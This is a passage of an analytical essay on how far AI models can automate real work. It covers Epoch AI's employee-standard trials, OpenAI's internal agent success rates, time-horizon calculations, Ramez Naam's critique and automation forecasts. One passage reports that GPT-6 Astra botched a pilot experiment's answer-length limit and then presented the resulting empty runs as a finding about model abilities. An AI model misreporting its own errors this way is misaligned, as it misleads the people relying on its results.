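Epoch AI has since repeated this exercise on a larger scale. In October 2026, its staff gave six models 11 tasks and graded the work by the standards they apply to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but that every output would still have needed revision or been rejected. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,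 Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

In October, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a clean one. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but set too low a limit on the length of the models' answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported this as a finding about the models' abilities. Access to the organisation's files would not have prevented either mistake. Avoiding the first required noticing what the examples had in common, and avoiding the second required questioning a surprising result. Ho's 2025 account, in which AI lacks the necessary data, covers only part of the problem, because models also fail to use the context they have, as GPT-5 did with GDPval's shorter prompts.

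Epoch AI set the employee standard and its own staff applied it, and other employers might accept rougher work. Meeting 65% of the requirements also doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may be meeting the easier requirements. The test is also biased toward showing failure. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If tasks are removed once a model can do them, the test will always consist of tasks that models fail.

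### How the bottleneck moves

Much the same thing happens at work. Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three of his tasks, because he would move on to other work. He gives the example of Epoch AI's podcast, which staff have mostly prepared for by thinking up questions in advance. If Claude becomes better at that, the hard part will be understanding the questions well enough to ask good follow-ups and sensing what listeners would be curious about.

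Ho thinks this can go on for surprisingly long, though he holds the view loosely. AI's strengths don't match human intuitions about difficulty. He found writing an article easier than building the website, but expects AI to manage the website first. People also tend not to notice a bottleneck until they reach it. Anyone who forecasts when a job will be automated by estimating when AI will do one of its tasks will therefore tend to predict too early a date.

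The argument is about how long a job lasts, not how many people it will employ. If preparation used to take a day and follow-up questions take an hour, the podcast may need fewer staff even though nobody's role has disappeared. Similarly, Mertens and colleagues argue that automating part of a job can raise or lower wages, depending on how much expertise that part required.

Ho expects his own job to change little at a high level for the first year or two. Between 2027 and 2029, he expects AI to take over large parts of his current work. He would then manage several AIs, work around their odd weaknesses, and spend more time on ideas and on whatever is hard to put into a prompt. He expects it to take "a handful more years" after that before AI can do the whole job.

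## Records of AI in use, and the forecasts drawn from them

### Slow adoption or weak capability

Early in his essay for Epoch AI, Ho set aside the explanation that AI can already do much more than people ask of it. Apart from the survey by Lockey and colleagues, his evidence on this was a forecasting game by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, in which players estimated the chance that GPT-4 would succeed at various tasks. The median player seems to have done worse than someone who answered 50% every time. People who misjudge a model that badly probably won't use it for some of the work it could do.

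In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a stronger version of the explanation, which holds even if nobody misjudges AI. They argue that organisations are slow to adopt a new technology, however capable it is, because they first have to change how they work. On this view, people would still be writing their own emails in 2026 even if models had been fully able to do it for them in 2025.

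Surveys from 2026 show that many people use AI at work but few use it heavily. A quarter of US businesses used AI, as did more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures reported in December in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* found that 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

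These figures fit both explanations. A firm that tried AI and found it couldn't do the work looks much the same in a survey as one that never tried. Computing firms may use AI more because models are best at software, as Ho's first reason implies, or because such firms are quick to adopt new tools.

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compare groups with access to the same product to try to separate the effect of capability from other influences on use. The product is Codex, an OpenAI agent that opens files, runs commands and edits documents for the user. In the 28 days to 11 June 2026, fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users used it, compared with 17.3% of users on business accounts and nearly all of OpenAI's own staff. The researchers argue that if only capability mattered, use should be similar wherever the same model is available. They attribute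 the differences to access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for reviewing the output.

The comparison shows that adoption matters, but not how much. OpenAI's staff write far more software than the average ChatGPT user, so more of their work suits Codex. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters are a better test. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they made Codex their main AI tool around April 2026. But that finding compares Codex with ChatGPT, and doesn't show how much of the legal work either product does. The researchers' first item, access to files, is also close to what Ho calls missing context. An employer that hasn't connected its records to an AI has been slow to adopt it, but the AI also can't do the work without those records.

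Two studies cited by Johnston and colleagues examine how work changes after people adopt AI. In a field experiment, Dillon and colleagues (2025) gave workers an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. The workers saved time, especially on email, but there was little sign that the number or mix of their tasks changed. This result fits Ho's example, in which AI speeds up the typing but a person still handles the correspondence. Chen and colleagues (2026) found in job advertisements that employers wanted fewer people, with fewer skills, in jobs prone to automation, and more people, with more complex skills, in jobs where staff work alongside AI. However, advertisements show what employers want to hire, and an employer may cut hiring because it expects AI to do the work later.

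### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies' research departments are a better place to test what agents can do, because slow adoption can hardly explain agents' failures there. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The work is also mostly software, where models are strongest.

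Even so, the agents failed at more than half of the longer tasks. OpenAI's November report estimated that in October, without intervention, they completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success also varied widely by type of work within the company's research. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of jobs writing code to run and serve models.

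OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September as the first report in this series, used an AI classifier to examine work sessions, estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI updated the method for the November report, so the two reports' figures aren't directly comparable. AI estimates of human working time are also rough. In a February note on coding agents, METR (2026) said its own AI judge's estimates could be off by a factor of two to three, which is enough to move a task from one of OpenAI's bands to the next.

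OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could account for much of the rise in the agents' average success rate. Suppose that in March the researchers delegated only serving code, at which the agents succeeded 25% of the time, and that by October 39% of requests were for watching training runs, at which they succeeded 79% of the time, with the rest still for serving code. The average would have risen from 25% to 46% without the agents getting better at either task. However, in September OpenAI reported that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

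The published percentages also allow a rough estimate of a time horizon. The calculation below places each band at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws the kind of success curve METR uses through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied slope, $k$ | 1.0 | 0.66 |
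| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, within the range METR has found on benchmarks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% estimate is sensitive to small changes in the data because it extrapolates far below the shortest band. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. The 50% estimate is more robust, but still about a twelfth of the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported for the best public models.

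### Naam's critique

The writer Ramez Naam has put the most weight on this gap. He compared success rates inside OpenAI and Google with horizons derived from METR's trend, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, to estimate each model's METR horizon. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast of very rapid AI progress, was off by factors of 111 and 114.

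He also compared the companies' figures with the best model available on 1 September 2026, which has an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by his method. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's published bands give a similar estimate of 16 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or AI 2027 predicted.

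He lists three objections to his argument. The first is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, and it does seem to exaggerate the larger ratios. METR's 27-hour result was at 50% reliability and implies roughly 5½ to 6¾ hours at 80%, about a quarter of Naam's 26.7 hours. But dividing the 5½ to 6¾ hours by OpenAI's 12 minutes still gives a ratio of about 30, close to his figure of 33, so the smaller ratio doesn't depend on the index.

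Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so nobody outside can rule this out. But its public models don't suggest a lead nearly that large. In Epoch AI's October trial, Claude Fable 5.1 tied with GPT-6 Astra for first place.

The third objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system, or to get an unworkable idea to work. Such failures limit the success rate and lower the 80% horizon most. If a fifth of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 44 minutes instead of 16. METR's figure would still be about eight times as long. It also isn't obvious that forecasters should make this correction, since employees are often given tasks that can't be done as stated and have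 to find that out for themselves.

Part of the remaining gap may arise because METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR estimates how long a task would take someone new to the code. If OpenAI's classifier instead estimates the time for a researcher who already knows the code, the same work counts as a shorter task inside OpenAI. Even allowing for this, Naam's evidence supports Ho's view that an hour on METR's tests isn't equivalent to an hour of someone's working day. Naam's claim that the gap is growing is less secure, because it depends on a few months of data at a success rate that is hard to estimate.

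### How often people hand over short tasks

Usage data can also make models look better than benchmarks do. Anthropic's fourth Economic Index report examined conversations from November 2025, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had estimated that model's 50% horizon at about two hours. In Anthropic's data, success fell to 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours through its programming interface, which mostly businesses use, and for tasks of about 19 hours on the Claude.ai website.

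The results differ from OpenAI's largely because success is defined differently. OpenAI's 46% covers only tasks that agents finished without intervention. Claude's users could split a task into steps, check each one and have the model correct its mistakes, and the conversation could still count as a success. They also tended to bring tasks they expected to work. The 19-hour figure therefore describes a person and a model working together, and is little evidence of how well the model can automate tasks. On Claude.ai, people worked with the model in 52% of conversations and delegated a task outright in 45%.

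Anthropic had estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in US labour productivity. The same report lowers this to 1.2 points on the Claude.ai data and 1.0 on the business data after allowing for the tasks that Claude fails. The estimated gain falls by a third or more, but much of it remains because people can still save time with a tool that sometimes fails.

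Ho ended his essay by asking how often people use AI for one-minute tasks, ten-minute tasks and so on. The nearest figures come from OpenAI's sample of individual Codex users in May 2026:

| Estimated human time for the task | Users who made at least one such request |
|---|---|
| More than 30 minutes | 80.6% |
| More than 1 hour | 70.2% |
| More than 8 hours | 25.6% |

The table counts people, so someone who made one long request and a hundred short ones counts the same as someone who made only long ones. Fewer than 1% of individual users use Codex, so the 70.2% is less than 0.7% of OpenAI's individual customers. The table also covers what people asked for, whether or not the agent succeeded.

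According to PPC Land's account of a report by Anthropic (2026), the average task people did with Claude in February 2026 took about 14 minutes and would have taken a person alone about 184. A few very long tasks can greatly raise an average, so these figures don't show how common ten-minute tasks are. The data from either company also don't show how many ten-minute tasks people still did without AI, which we would need to know to answer Ho's question about automation.

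### From time horizons to dates

Forecasters also use horizons to predict when AI will take over AI research. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It predicts when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of such forecasts, calls METR's horizon measure the main input to the *AI 2027* timeline.

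The method is to choose the horizon that such a coder would need, then ask when the trend will reach it. The answer depends heavily on whether the trend speeds up. Suppose a superhuman coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 15 minutes in early 2025, which leaves 13 doublings. If the first takes $T$ months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, $n$ doublings take

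$$T\,\frac{1-0.9^{n}}{0.1}\ \text{months.}$$

Counting from March 2025, this gives:

| First doubling | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | October 2032 | July 2029 |
| 4 months | July 2029 | September 2027 |

These inputs are illustrative, but AI 2027 did assume the trend would keep speeding up, and its dates fall near the early end of the table. This is a strong assumption, because if the first doubling takes four months, the formula gives no more than 40 months for any number of doublings. The horizon would therefore become infinite by July 2028. All four dates in the table start from the same measurement, but the earliest and latest are five years apart.

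Ho thought his three reasons partly explained why other researchers expected a longer wait. His point about subjects applies less here than to office work, since METR's tests come closest to measuring a coder's work, but reliability and context still matter. If the time horizon on real work inside AI companies stays 30 times shorter than on METR's tasks, catching up takes about five more doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace. The forecast would be off by much more if Naam is right that horizons on real work are also growing more slowly.

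Ho also called it crucial how far a shortage of computing power for experiments holds back AI research, but he left that question for a later essay. An agent that writes the code for an experiment in a minute still has to wait for the experiment to run. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but its supply of computing power had also grown a lot, so the agents can't account for all of the increase. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other obstacles fall away. EconoTimes reported that in a survey for the November report, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents, but only 30% of the team's computing power. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that teams could already spare people more easily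 than computing power.

Even so, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November 2026. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The authors' main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

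METR had published an estimate of that kind five days earlier. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress on clearly defined tasks may also not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

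The acceleration and Naam's short horizons can both be real, because AI can speed up research without automating it. A researcher who runs several agents at once gains from those that succeed and can restart or correct the rest. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. OpenAI also announced in the report that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is consistent with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks only because the intern works under human direction.

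Full automation of AI research would require AI to also direct the research. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced by August, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and Ho expects the same in his own job. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

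The rest of the economy will be harder to automate than AI companies, where most of the work is digital, programs can score many of the results, the company owns the relevant files, and staff are eager to use agents. Ho cites an estimate that only about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, and software accounts for a smaller share. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, but their forecast covers only what AI will be able to do. An AI that good would close most of the gap in performance between subjects and remove much of the unreliability, but employers would still have to give it the context it needs.
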